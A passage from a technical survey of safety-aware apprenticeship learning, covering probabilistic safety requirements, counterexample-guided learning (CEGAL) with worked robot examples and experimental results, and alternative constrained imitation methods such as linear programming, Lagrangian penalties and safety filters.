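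From the path, the robot has an 86.2% chance of never falling into the ditch. From the verge, the chance is only 51.7%, so the verge fails the inner condition. The probability that the robot reaches the depot without touching the verge is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71.4%. It therefore meets the nested requirement for q = 0.5 and fails it for q = 0.9. It would also fail for q = 0.8, although it meets a plain requirement to avoid the ditch with probability 80%. The nested formula counts a run as a failure if the robot crosses the verge, even if it gets back. The designer needs to label only the ditch, because the calculation shows that the verge is dangerous.

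The *SC2* algorithm adds to each state a record of the probabilities that the agent still has to guarantee, and allows only choices of action consistent with that record. It builds on *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), which proved that a form of value iteration can find policies for such requirements. The *SC2* paper proves that the agent satisfies the requirement throughout training and ends with the highest reward of any safe policy. The experiments used q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 on four simulated tasks, the largest a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states. They report only the rewards, because the requirement holds by construction. That guarantee depends on knowing the transition probabilities relevant to safety. The algorithm also needs a reward to maximise, so an apprentice would first have to infer one from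 the demonstrations, which the experiments do not test.

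## Learning with a model checker that returns counterexamples

Designers usually check a policy only after training has finished. In the pipeline that *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes, a solver takes a trained policy and either establishes a guarantee or finds a violation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) likewise trains an imitation policy by behavioural cloning, then applies probabilistic model checking. If the check fails, the designer knows the policy is bad but has no replacement. In the 8 × 8 grid, for example, running Abbeel and Ng's algorithm again on the same demonstrations would probably give a policy much like the first, which had an 82.6% unsafe probability. Zhou and Li instead check the policy inside the learning loop and use the failures they find in place of the bad examples that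 experts rarely supply.

Zhou and Li call their task the safety-aware apprenticeship learning problem. Given an MDP\R, a set of demonstrations and a PCTL requirement Φ, the learner has to find a policy that satisfies Φ and whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. Such a policy may not exist. For example, the delivery robot can drive straight along the ditch or detour through the yard, and its features are "at the depot" and "in the ditch". An expert who drives straight has feature expectations of (8.1, 0.9) and ends up in the ditch in 10% of runs. If Φ limits that probability to 5% and ε is 0.5, the straight route is too dangerous, and the detour, with feature expectations of (8.1, 0), is too far from the expert at a distance of 0.9. Zhou and Li therefore relax the closeness requirement. Their algorithm keeps the safety requirement fixed and looks for a policy as close to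 the expert as it can find.

### Finding a set of paths that breaks the bound

A single run into the ditch refutes the requirement "never enter the ditch", but a limit of 5% allows some such runs, so a counterexample to a probability bound is a set of paths. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, point out that model checking does not produce such a set as a by-product, so generating one requires a dedicated algorithm.

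A counterexample to the requirement P≤p*[true U≤t unsafe] is a set of paths whose total probability is above p*. Each path begins in the starting state and stops the first time it enters an unsafe state, within t steps. Its probability is the product of its transition probabilities. A minimal counterexample uses as few paths as possible. Suppose a policy has four paths into unsafe states, with probabilities 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and p* = 0.10. No single path exceeds the bound, but the two most probable ones add up to 0.11, so they form a minimal counterexample. The paths with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04 are not a counterexample, because their total only equals the bound.

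Repeatedly taking the most probable remaining path gives a smallest set. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) showed in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* how to find the paths in that order. They give each move in the Markov chain a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Probabilities multiply along a path, so lengths add, and the most probable path is the shortest. A standard algorithm for the k shortest paths can then list paths in this order until their total probability passes p*. The step limit t becomes a limit on the number of moves in each path.

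The robot on the narrow path beside the ditch had a 12.1% chance of falling in within four steps, and it could do so in four ways.

| Route into the ditch | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Path, verge, ditch | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| Path, path, verge, ditch | 2.40% | 10.40% |
| Path, verge, path, verge, ditch | 0.96% | 11.36% |
| Path, path, path, verge, ditch | 0.72% | 12.08% |

Two paths are enough to refute a bound of 10%, but refuting a bound of 12% takes all four. If a policy only just exceeds the bound, the counterexample can need a very long list of paths. In *Representing PCTL counterexamples*, Damman (2008) found that the number of paths may grow exponentially in practice. When the counterexample for the actual bound is large, Zhou and Li suggest generating one for a smaller p*, which keeps only the most probable paths.

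Another way to avoid the long list is to return a piece of the Markov chain. *The COMICS Tool* (2012) presents the generator that Zhou and Li use. It computes a critical subsystem, which is a subset of the states such that the paths within it together have enough probability to break the bound. For the robot, the subsystem is the path, the verge and the ditch, with the moves between them. It leaves out the depot and covers all four rows of the table.

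### The CEGAL algorithm

Zhou and Li's algorithm, CounterExample Guided Apprenticeship Learning (CEGAL), takes as input the MDP\R, the features φ, the expert's estimated feature expectations μ_E, the requirement Φ and the tolerance ε. It also needs an initial policy π⁰ that satisfies Φ. This can be the safest possible policy, but a much cruder one is often enough, such as staying in the first cell of the grid.

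The algorithm keeps a list Π_S of policies that have passed the check and a list CEX of counterexamples. It treats a counterexample much like a set of demonstrations, with feature expectations μ_c of its own. The learner chooses reward weights w by solving

max over w, min over π, π̃ in Π_S and c in CEX, of w·[ k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1−k)(μ_π̃ − μ_c) ]

where w has Euclidean length at most 1 and k is a number between 0 and 1. The term with μ_E is the objective of ordinary apprenticeship learning. The term with μ_c looks for a reward under which the safe policies outperform the failures. At k = 1 the counterexamples have no influence, and at k = 0 the expert has none.

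The loop adjusts k as it runs and keeps a lower limit for k. A step length α and a small tolerance σ control the search.

1. If π⁰ is within ε of the expert, return it. Otherwise put it in Π_S, set k to 1 and the lower limit to 0, and run ordinary apprenticeship learning to get a first candidate.
2. Check the candidate against Φ with a model checker.
3. If it passes and is within ε of the expert, return it. If it passes but is further away, add it to Π_S, raise the lower limit to the current k and set k back to 1.
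4. If it fails, generate a counterexample and add it to CEX. If k is within σ of the lower limit, stop and return the policy in Π_S closest to the expert. Otherwise replace k with α × (lower limit) + (1−α) × k.
5. Find the weights w for this k, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ and go back to step 2.

The algorithm moves k towards its lower limit after each failure, which gives the counterexamples more weight, and resets k to 1 after each success, so that the next attempt follows the expert as closely as possible.

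The delivery robot illustrates the loop. The expert drives straight, the bound is 5%, ε is 0.5 and α is 0.5. Here the robot can also wait at the gate forever, which is safe and has feature expectations (0, 0), so this policy serves as π⁰. Ordinary apprenticeship learning reproduces the straight route, which violates the bound. The counterexample is the single path from the gate to the ditch, with feature totals (0, 0.9).

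| Round | k | Direction of w (depot, ditch) | Policy | Chance of the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ordinary learning | Straight | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | (4.05, 0) | Straight, tied with the detour | 10% |
| 3 | 0.25 | (2.03, −0.45) | Detour | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 1) | Straight | 10% |
| 5 | 0.625 | (0, 1) | Straight | 10% |

In round 2 the weight on the ditch is exactly zero, and the solver happens to choose the straight route. In round 3 the weight is negative, so the solver chooses the detour. The lower limit is now 0.25 and k returns to 1. In round 4 the learner infers an odd reward for being in the ditch, because the detour matches the expert's time at the depot and the only remaining difference is the expert's time in the ditch. After that failure k becomes 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, which is still too high. At 0.4375 the ditch weight is negative again. The lower limit keeps rising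 towards 0.5 until k can no longer change, and the algorithm returns the detour.

That is the best result CEGAL can reach, but a better policy exists. A robot that tossed a coin at the gate would meet the 5% bound exactly and be only 0.45 from the expert, which solves the original problem. CEGAL cannot find this policy because each of its candidates is optimal for a fixed reward, and the solver returns an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Model checkers can also handle policies that randomise, and *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes how to verify them.

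The counterexample term is also flawed because its definition, taken literally, compares sums over very different numbers of steps. A failing path stops when it enters an unsafe state, but a policy's feature expectations add up forever. With γ = 0.99, a path that fails at step 10 can accumulate at most about 10.5 of any feature, while a policy can accumulate 100. Safe policies may therefore have higher totals than the counterexample on features unrelated to danger.

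### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and Li prove that if π⁰ satisfies Φ, then CEGAL returns a policy π* that satisfies Φ and is no further from the expert than π⁰:

‖μ_E − μ(π*)‖₂ ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π⁰)‖₂

The proof covers each step where the algorithm can stop. A policy returned in step 3 has just passed the check and is within ε of the expert. It is closer to the expert than π⁰ is, since otherwise the algorithm would have returned π⁰ at the start. In step 4, the algorithm picks the policy closest to the expert from Π_S, which includes π⁰ and contains only policies that satisfy Φ.

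The safety guarantee comes from the model checker, and this argument for it does not use the counterexamples. The same theorem would hold if a program that proposes policies at random replaced the learner, provided the check and the list stayed in place. Only experiments can show whether the counterexamples help the learner find better policies.

The guarantee of closeness can be almost worthless, because π⁰ may not do the task. Suppose the depot is the robot's only feature. The counterexample and waiting at the gate then both have a feature total of 0, so the learner gives the depot a positive weight whatever k is. The two routes tie under that reward. If the solver always breaks the tie in favour of the straight route, every candidate fails and CEGAL returns the policy of waiting at the gate forever. This result satisfies the theorem, even though the detour is perfectly safe and matches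 the expert's feature expectations exactly.

A smaller distance also does not always mean better performance, although Zhou and Li describe it that way. A policy that differs from the expert by 5 in a feature with no weight in the true reward loses nothing, while one that differs by 4 in the only feature that counts may lose 4. The distance limits the worst-case loss. This limit is useful when the distance is below ε, but much less useful when the distance is only below that of a policy that stands still.

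### Termination and cost

CEGAL always stops, but the proven limit on the number of rounds is very high. The experiments used α = 0.5 and σ = 10⁻⁵. Each failure halves the gap between k and its lower limit, so after 17 failures in a row the gap is below σ and the next failure ends the search. Each success raises the lower limit by at least (1−α)σ, or 0.000005, so there can be at most 200,000 successes before the limit reaches 1. At that point the counterexamples no longer matter, and the algorithm becomes ordinary apprenticeship learning that stops at the first unsafe policy. In the worst case, the phase before that takes about 3.2 million rounds.

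Zhou and Li stopped their runs after 50 rounds, a stopping rule the proof doesn't cover. The theorem still holds if the program then returns the closest policy in Π_S, but the unfinished search may have missed better policies.

In each round the learner first solves a second-order cone program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves in polynomial time. Model checking time grows polynomially with the number of states. The table gives the average times, in seconds, that Zhou and Li measured for the other parts of a round on square grids, using a desktop computer with a quad-core processor.

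| States | Optimal policy | Feature expectations | Model checking | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.014 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3.12 | 0.035 |
| 4,096 | 6.52 | 25.88 | 22.88 | 1.59 |

The total rises from 3.3 seconds at 1,024 states to about 57 seconds at 4,096, so four times as many states take 17 times as long. Fifty rounds on the largest grid would take about 47 minutes. That is manageable, but 4,096 states is a small model. A robot arm with six joints, each divided into only ten positions, has a million states, even without including joint speeds.

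Newer tools can reduce part of this computation. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes COOL-MC, a program that connects learned policies to a model checker. The program begins at the starting state and adds only the states that the policy can reach, which can make the check much smaller. CEGAL would still have to compute an optimal policy in every round, which requires considering alternatives to the policy being checked.

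### The experiments

In the 8 × 8 grid, CEGAL produced a policy with an unsafe probability of 19.0% for p* = 20% and one with 4.2% for p* = 5%. The expert's unsafe probability was 24.6%, which would fail both bounds. The inferred reward was low in the unsafe cells as well as high around the goal, so the counterexamples supplied information about unsafe cells that the successful demonstrations had left out. Zhou and Li do not report how often these policies reached the goal or how closely they matched the expert, so the results do not show how much task performance CEGAL gave up to meet the bounds.

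In the cart-pole experiment, the features were 30 functions of the distance to 30 states spread evenly over the state space. The pole stayed up for all 200 steps in every demonstration. Zhou and Li used the safest possible policy, which averaged 8 steps, as π⁰. They measured the average number of steps over 5,000 runs in the simulator, but calculated the unsafe probabilities from the sampled model.

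| Cart-pole | Rounds | Average steps (higher is better) | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2 | 165 | 49.1% |
| p* = 30% | 10 | 121 | 17.2% |
| p* = 25% | 14 | 136 | 9.3% |
| p* = 20% | 10 | 122 | 17.2% |
| p* = 15% | 22 | 118 | 6.9% |
| p* = 10% | 22 | 136 | 7.2% |
| p* = 5% | 50 | 83 | 0.04% |

Every policy meets its bound. For bounds of 10% and above, CEGAL achieves 71% to 82% as many steps as ordinary learning, with a far lower unsafe probability. At p* = 5%, the search reached the 50-round cap and the average fell to 83 steps, which is still ten times the average for π⁰.

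The results don't change steadily with the bound. The policy for p* = 10% is safer than the ones for 20%, 25% and 30%, and it keeps the pole up at least as long as any of them. A designer who could accept a 30% risk would therefore get a better policy by running CEGAL with p* = 10%, and any policy that meets the stricter bound on the same requirement also meets the looser one. The unevenness is unsurprising because the search jumps between values of k, and a slightly different bound changes which candidates pass, which counterexamples accumulate and when the loop stops. It is sensible to run the algorithm for several bounds at least as strict as the real one and keep the best policy.

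In mountain-car, the car had 66 steps to reach the top, and the expert took 40 on average. The 20 features were mostly distances to chosen states, as in cart-pole.

| Mountain-car | Rounds | Average steps (lower is better) | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 50 | 54 | 69.2% |
| p* = 60% | 9 | 57 | 43.4% |
| p* = 50% | 17 | 55 | 47.2% |
| p* = 40% | 26 | 61 | 29.3% |
| p* = 30% | 17 | 64 | 18.9% |
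| p* = 20% | 40 | Never reached the top | 4.9% |

Ordinary learning made the car drive fast up the left slope to gain as much height as possible. CEGAL reduced the unsafe probability to 43.4% and added only three steps. With the bound p* set to 20%, however, the car never reached the top in time, although its unsafe probability was only 4.9%, well below the bound. The stricter bound of 50% also led to a higher unsafe probability than the bound of 60%.

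Zhou and Li attribute the loss of performance to tighter safety conditions, which leave the agent less room to manoeuvre, but that can't be the whole explanation. The demonstrators kept the pole up for 200 steps and drove to the top in 40, and they broke no rule in any of the 2,000 recordings for each task. Unless someone had discarded many failed attempts, the rules left plenty of room for good performance, so something in the learner must account for much of the loss. It chose from policies that never randomise, planned in a rough model built from samples, and could describe the reward only as a weighted sum of distance features. The experiments don't separate these causes.

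Hand-made features also limit what CEGAL can learn from a counterexample, because it can change the weights but not the features. The grid's features already indicated the lowest-reward cells, and a designer who doesn't know where the dangers are would have trouble choosing such features. In cart-pole and mountain-car, spreading 18 or 30 reference points over the whole state space required no such knowledge, and CEGAL still cut the unsafe probability sharply.

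Zhou and Li had access to the simulator and could have counted the unsafe runs among the 5,000, but they report only the number of steps. The unsafe probabilities in both tables therefore hold only for the sampled models. Other model-based methods have the same problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice designers seldom know the dynamics relevant to safety.

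### Two agents

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a master's project at Imperial College London, extends CEGAL to several agents. It replaces the MDP with a Markov game, in which the next state depends on the actions of all the agents. The demonstrations come from one expert per agent, and each expert's behaviour must be a best response to that of the others. The loop is otherwise the same, except that the candidate in each round is a set of policies, one for each agent.

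The experiment placed two agents in an 8 × 8 grid like the earlier one, with a safety bound of p* = 25%, 4,096 steps and a cap of 200 rounds. The agents had unsafe probabilities of 92% and 87% without the safety check, and 34% and 26% with it. Zhao presents this as evidence that the algorithm lowers the risk. It did lower the risk, but both agents still exceeded the bound. A correct run of CEGAL from a safe initial policy can't return a policy that exceeds the bound. Perhaps the initial policies were unsafe, the program returned an unverified candidate when it reached the cap, or the program contained an error. Zhao does not discuss the discrepancy.

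The two agents moved independently and didn't interact, so the experiment doesn't test the situations where a multi-agent method would be useful. Each agent could have learned alone in a model with 64 states. The joint model had 4,096 states, which raised the time per round to about 54 seconds. Two agents on a 16 × 16 grid had 65,536 joint states, and each round took about an hour and three-quarters. At that rate, 200 rounds would take about two weeks. The safety requirement also applied to each agent separately. If the two agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of them enters an unsafe cell is 51%, and no check on a single agent can rule out a collision between them.

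### Other ways to learn from a failed check

Zhou and Li compared CEGAL with ordinary apprenticeship learning, which has neither a model checker nor counterexamples, so we can't tell from their results how much the counterexamples contribute. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested this contribution separately, but for a different kind of learner. Their program improves decision-tree policies using a known reward and known, deterministic dynamics. A verifier tracks the set of all reachable states step by step until some of them violate the safety rule. In cart-pole, the program then starts half of the new training runs from ten steps before the violation, because a pole that is already falling can't be saved.

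In cart-pole, the average number of steps for which the verifier could prove a policy safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 out of 200. With counterexamples, the loop got as far in two rounds as it did in ten without them. In mountain-car, where the policy had to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that it does. These results from König and colleagues are good evidence that counterexamples speed up the search. This has not yet been tested for CEGAL, which uses counterexamples to choose a reward rather than where training starts.

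Ji and Filieri also use counterexamples to train the agent. When the agent breaks the safety requirement too often, a generator extracts a small part of the learned model in which the violations occur. The agent trains in that part offline, with a penalty for unsafe states, before it returns to the real environment. The generator can produce several different counterexamples to the same requirement by excluding moves that earlier ones used. Violations during exploration fell by 40.3% on average compared with two standard algorithms. The method doesn't eliminate violations, and it needs a reward.

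A counterexample can also serve as a demonstration for the agent to copy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026) uses a verification tool as an expert that corrects the agent whenever its policy fails. This reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70% in two puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. Describing a version for small problems, Raviv writes that the counterexample itself becomes the expert's demonstration. That makes sense if the formula states something that should be false, such as "the agent never reaches the goal", because a path that refutes it solves the puzzle. CEGAL's counterexamples are paths into unsafe states, so copying them would teach the agent unsafe behaviour.

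*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) describes a method closer to apprenticeship learning, for agents that cannot see the full state. The learner asks an expert, called the oracle, which action to take after a given history. It builds a small controller from the answers, and a model checker tests the controller against a probability bound. If the controller fails, the learner searches the counterexample's paths for a point where the oracle would have acted differently. Such a point must exist if the oracle is safe and always chooses the same action after the same history. If the oracle agreed with the controller along every path, it would follow each path with the same probability and also break the bound. Once the learner finds the disagreement, it knows which of the controller's actions to correct.

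This approach needs neither a reward nor features, so it avoids two of CEGAL's weaknesses. Any controller the procedure returns satisfies the requirement in the model. But the expert has to be available to answer questions, so recorded demonstrations aren't enough. If the expert's policy is unsafe, the learner may find no disagreement and have nothing to correct. CEGAL can still learn from such an expert, as it did in the grid.

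Other researchers build the requirement into the learning itself. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) infers a reward and a policy together, subject to a temporal logic formula, and finds a locally optimal solution. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) learn an automaton instead of a reward. The automaton describes which sequences of events complete the task. In one example, an underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, and avoid coral reefs. The learning algorithm builds the automaton by merging states that look alike in the demonstrations, and it enforces the safety rule throughout, so the finished automaton accepts no unsafe sequence.

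A planner then treats the surroundings as an opponent and computes a strategy that completes the task whatever the opponent does. This is stricter than a probability bound, because the robot must not enter an unsafe state in any run that the model allows. The approach suits cases where such a strategy exists. The robot on the narrow path beside the ditch has none, because it could slip even when moving slowly, so its designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

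## Solving for the closest policy that meets the bound

CEGAL searches through rewards and considers only deterministic policies, so it can miss the best safe policy even when the agent has just two routes. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve directly for the policy's visit counts, without searching for a reward. A standard solver finds the counts closest to the expert's that satisfy the flow equations and the safety bound.

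Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, formulate apprenticeship learning as a linear program. The objective and constraints of a linear program are all weighted sums of the unknowns, and fast general-purpose solvers exist. They solve a single program, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a new planning problem in every round. On a 24 × 24 grid with 576 features, the linear program took 1.9 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for the fastest version of an iterative algorithm. Their formulation has no safety limit, but Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, point out that methods of this type extend naturally to safety constraints.

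### The program and its constraints

Let xₜ(s,a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there. To meet a bound p* over H steps, the learner minimises the distance between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's:

‖ Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ φ(s) xₜ(s,a) − μ_E ‖

The starting distribution fixes the totals at step 0:

Σₐ x₀(s,a) = p₀(s)

After that, the agent can be in state s only if it moved there from some state s′:

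Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s,a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) xₜ(s′,a′)

These are the flow equations from before, with the discount removed and a separate copy for each step. If unsafe states are absorbing, the safety limit is one more line, in which the sum runs over all unsafe states s and all actions a:

Σ x_H(s,a) ≤ p*

The total at step H then includes every run that entered earlier. Finally, no xₜ(s,a) may be negative. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses the same step-by-step flow equations for a problem with no expert to match, minimising one expected cost while keeping a second one below a limit.

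The time index is necessary because discounted totals over a whole run don't give the probability of entering an unsafe state. It also lets the policy depend on how many steps remain. But the sum in the objective now stops at step H. With γ = 0.99 and H = 64, a feature's discounted total over an unlimited run can reach 100, and 52 of that comes from later steps. The learner has to cut off the expert's totals at the same point, and then ignores what the policy does afterwards.

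Absorbing states can also distort the task. In the 8 × 8 grid, an agent can walk through an unsafe cell and still reach the goal, so turning that cell into a trap would change the agent's feature totals. A designer can instead add a yes/no flag to the state that switches on at the first unsafe entry and stays on. The safety limit then applies to the sum over flagged states. Once the flag is on, though, nothing in the program keeps the agent from entering a second unsafe cell unless the designer limits that too.

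The solution gives the policy directly:

πₜ(a|s) = xₜ(s,a) / Σ_b xₜ(s,b)

Syed and colleagues proved for the discounted case that the solution is this policy's occupancy measure. The policy's unsafe probability in the model therefore equals the total that the safety constraint limits. If the policy never reaches a state, the denominator is zero and the program does not specify an action there. This is harmless in the model, but a real robot that enters such a state needs a sensible default action.

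The designer chooses a distance measure based on what the unknown reward might be. Kamoutsi and colleagues add up the absolute differences between features, which gives the largest possible loss if each reward weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1. This keeps the program linear. Euclidean distance makes it a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers also handle. With either measure, the solver finds the closest policy that meets the bound or shows that none exists. CEGAL, by contrast, guarantees only a policy no further from the expert than the one it started with.

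The drawback is that the problem can become large. With five actions per cell, 64 steps and the binary flag, the 8 × 8 grid gives about 41,000 unknowns. With 4,096 states instead of 64, there would be about 2.6 million.

### Two routes and one bound

Suppose a robot can take a short route, which is unsafe with probability 0.20, or a long one, which is unsafe with probability 0.02. The expert always takes the short route, and the bound is p* = 0.10. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, the safety limit becomes

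0.20q + 0.02(1 − q) ≤ 0.10

so q can be at most 0.08/0.18, or 44.4%. Feature expectations are linear in the visit counts, so the distance from the expert is 1 − q times the distance between the two routes, whatever the features are.

| Policy | Short route taken | Unsafe probability | Distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| Closest safe policy | 44.4% | 10% | 0.56 |
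| Always long | 0% | 2% | 1 |

A deterministic policy can meet the bound only by always taking the long route. The mixture also meets the bound and is 44% closer to the expert. Bura and colleagues note that an MDP with a cost limit may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

The solution lies exactly on the bound, which leaves no room for error in the model. If the short route's true unsafe probability is 0.22, the mixture is unsafe 10.9% of the time. A designer who suspects an error of that size can plan with 0.22 and take the short route 40% of the time. Bura and colleagues do something similar for an agent that is still learning its model. They add a penalty to the estimated cost of each action, and the penalty is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried.

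The objective also matters when the expert is unsafe. If the only feature is "ended in an unsafe state", minimising the distance still gives the 44% mixture, because it reproduces the expert's accidents as far as the bound allows. Syed and colleagues instead use a one-sided objective. They assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, and they maximise the smallest margin by which the policy beats the expert on any feature. With that single feature counted as bad, their objective selects the long route. If arriving early is added as a good feature, the long route does worse than the expert on it, and the mixture can be the best choice again.

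Syed and colleagues also show how to convert a mixture that picks one policy at the start of each run into a single policy that randomises at each step. The conversion averages the occupancy measures rather than the action probabilities. Suppose policy A reaches a junction in 90% of runs and turns left there, while policy B reaches it in 10% of runs and turns right. The policy converted from an even mixture of the two should turn left at the junction 90% of the time, not 50%, because 90% of the runs that reach the junction follow A. The conversion preserves the feature expectations and, with a time index, the unsafe probability.

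### Is it acceptable to draw lots over risk?

In 44% of runs, the robot takes a route with twice the permitted unsafe probability. These runs arguably break the rule, and averaging them with safer ones hides this. Bura and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their own method. Because the method limits an average, the system could enter harmful states a small fraction of the time. They say this might be "completely unacceptable" in some settings, such as a power grid with automatic breakers.

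In the two-route example, the robot itself creates the extra risk by picking the 20% route when a 2% route is available, only because the expert would have done so. One reply is that every policy has runs whose risk rises partway through. The robot beside the ditch is in more danger once it slips onto the verge, even if its policy never randomises, but there the environment creates the extra risk.

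Whether this is tolerable depends on what the bound is meant to protect. If an operator sends out 1,000 robots and cares about the number of wrecks, the mixture wrecks about 100, which the bound allows. If each robot carries a passenger, those on the short route face ten times the risk of the other passengers. Assigning routes by lot might be fair if every passenger has the same chance of each route. It is harder to defend if the danger is to people who live beside the short route, because every robot that passes puts them at risk.

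A designer who rejects the lottery can apply the 10% bound again just after the robot has chosen its route. Only the long route then passes. Applying the bound at every later step would be too strict, because even a cautious robot can end up by bad luck in a state with a risk above 10%. The designer can also lower p*, which reduces the use of the short route by 5.6 percentage points for each percentage point removed from the bound.

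### Why an inferred reward cannot replace the bound

Suppose the expert prefers the short route but obeys the 10% bound, and so takes it 44.4% of the time. A learner that ignores the bound and runs inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes this behaviour optimal. That reward must give both routes the same total, because otherwise always taking the route with the higher total would be better than mixing. The inferred reward therefore misses the expert's preference for the short route. It also makes always taking the short route optimal, with an unsafe probability of 20%.

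Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in Proposition 1 of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. For some constrained MDPs, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer from an optimal safe expert leaves at least one unsafe policy optimal. Their proof uses a single state with two actions. Each action has its own cost of 1 and its own limit of ½, so the only policy that meets both limits picks each action half the time. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value the actions equally, and then always choosing the same action is optimal too.

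The proposition covers only some problems. In the two-route example, a solver that breaks the tie in favour of the long route returns a safe policy, but in the proof's example no tie-break helps because both deterministic policies are unsafe. The proposition also applies only to policies that are exactly optimal for the inferred reward. A maximum entropy learner randomises more evenly the closer two actions are in value, so in the proof's example it would choose each action half the time and meet both limits.

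That fix depends on the symmetry of the example. Lindner and colleagues tested three versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on 10 × 10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, and none of them learned safe policies. In a driving simulator, policies learned this way usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances where these conflicted with the reward. These tests were harder than plain imitation because the agent had to combine what it had learned from several experts with a new reward, but they show that the problem also occurs outside an artificial example with one state.

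### Large problems and the rising penalty

A table of visit counts is impractical for a robot with cameras or continuous joint angles. Kamoutsi and colleagues shrink the program by writing the table as a weighted sum of a few chosen patterns. They replace the hard constraints with a penalty and improve the weights using random samples, so the work per round doesn't depend on the number of states. The result may satisfy the flow equations only approximately. They prove that the true occupancy measure can differ from the computed one by up to the total flow error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 could produce a difference of 0.1. A designer who adds a safety limit to this version would have to check the final policy separately.

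Most methods for large problems build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a policy network against a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. The policy improves by trial and error, receiving a higher reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ideally, the agent's occupancy measure ends up matching the expert's, but nothing in this procedure limits the unsafe probability.

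The usual way to add a limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that adjusts itself. The policy minimises

distance from the expert + λ × (unsafe probability − p*)

and after each round the learner adds a step size η times the violation to λ, without letting λ fall below zero. The penalty therefore rises while the policy breaks the bound and falls while the policy is safer than it needs to be.

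The two-route example shows that λ can fail to settle, leaving the policy switching between routes. Suppose the distance between the routes is 1 and η is 10. Each extra unit of q brings the policy closer to the expert by 1 but adds 0.18λ in penalty, so the best policy always takes the short route when λ is below 5.56 and always takes the long route when λ is above it. The short route violates the bound by 0.10, which raises λ by 1. The long route meets the bound with a margin of 0.08, which lowers λ by 0.8. If λ starts at zero, the robot takes the short route for six rounds. After that, λ cycles between 4.8 and 6.4 indefinitely, with four short-route rounds and five long-route rounds in every nine.

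Averaged over rounds, the robot takes the short route 44.4% of the time, which is the correct answer. But the policy in any single round has an unsafe probability of either 20% or 2%, so a designer who keeps the last policy gets one of these two. As in Proposition 1, no fixed penalty makes the mixture the only best policy. Saving the policies from many rounds and drawing one at random would work. So would squaring the distance in this example, because λ then settles at 6.17, where the 44.4% mixture is the only best policy. In real training, a neural network also takes time to respond to a higher penalty, and λ keeps rising in the meantime, so the policy can overshoot and become far too cautious.

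Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, report that such multipliers oscillate and that the results are sensitive to the starting value. They try to steady the training by rewarding randomness in the policy. However, their algorithm, SCOPIL, does not solve the problem treated here, because it assumes that the agent receives a reward at every step. It also has no labels for unsafe states and no p*. Its constraint keeps the policy within a distance δ of the demonstrated behaviour, so λ rises when the agent departs from the expert, whether or not it is in danger, and an unsafe expert would satisfy the constraint. In practice, the distance is the standard behavioural cloning loss, which measures how unlikely the expert's recorded actions are under the policy.

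SCOPIL did well when the experts were careful. In a simulated maze where the agent tilts a board to roll a marble past forbidden zones, it averaged 0.087 violations per game after 40 demonstrations. A method that infers costs from the demonstrations averaged 1.54, and one that only maximises the reward averaged 1.99. In a harder maze with nine forbidden zones, SCOPIL averaged 1.71. All the tests began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they give little evidence of how safe the agent would be elsewhere.

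### Alternating imitation with safety corrections

Another approach keeps imitation and safety as separate training steps. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, start with a safety filter, a program that takes a proposed action and returns the closest action it can certify as safe. Training alternates between one ordinary step towards the expert's actions and several steps that move the network's own actions towards the filter's corrections. The filter recomputes its corrections before each of these correction steps, and the number of them grows slowly during training, up to eight in the main experiment. The finished network drives without the filter.

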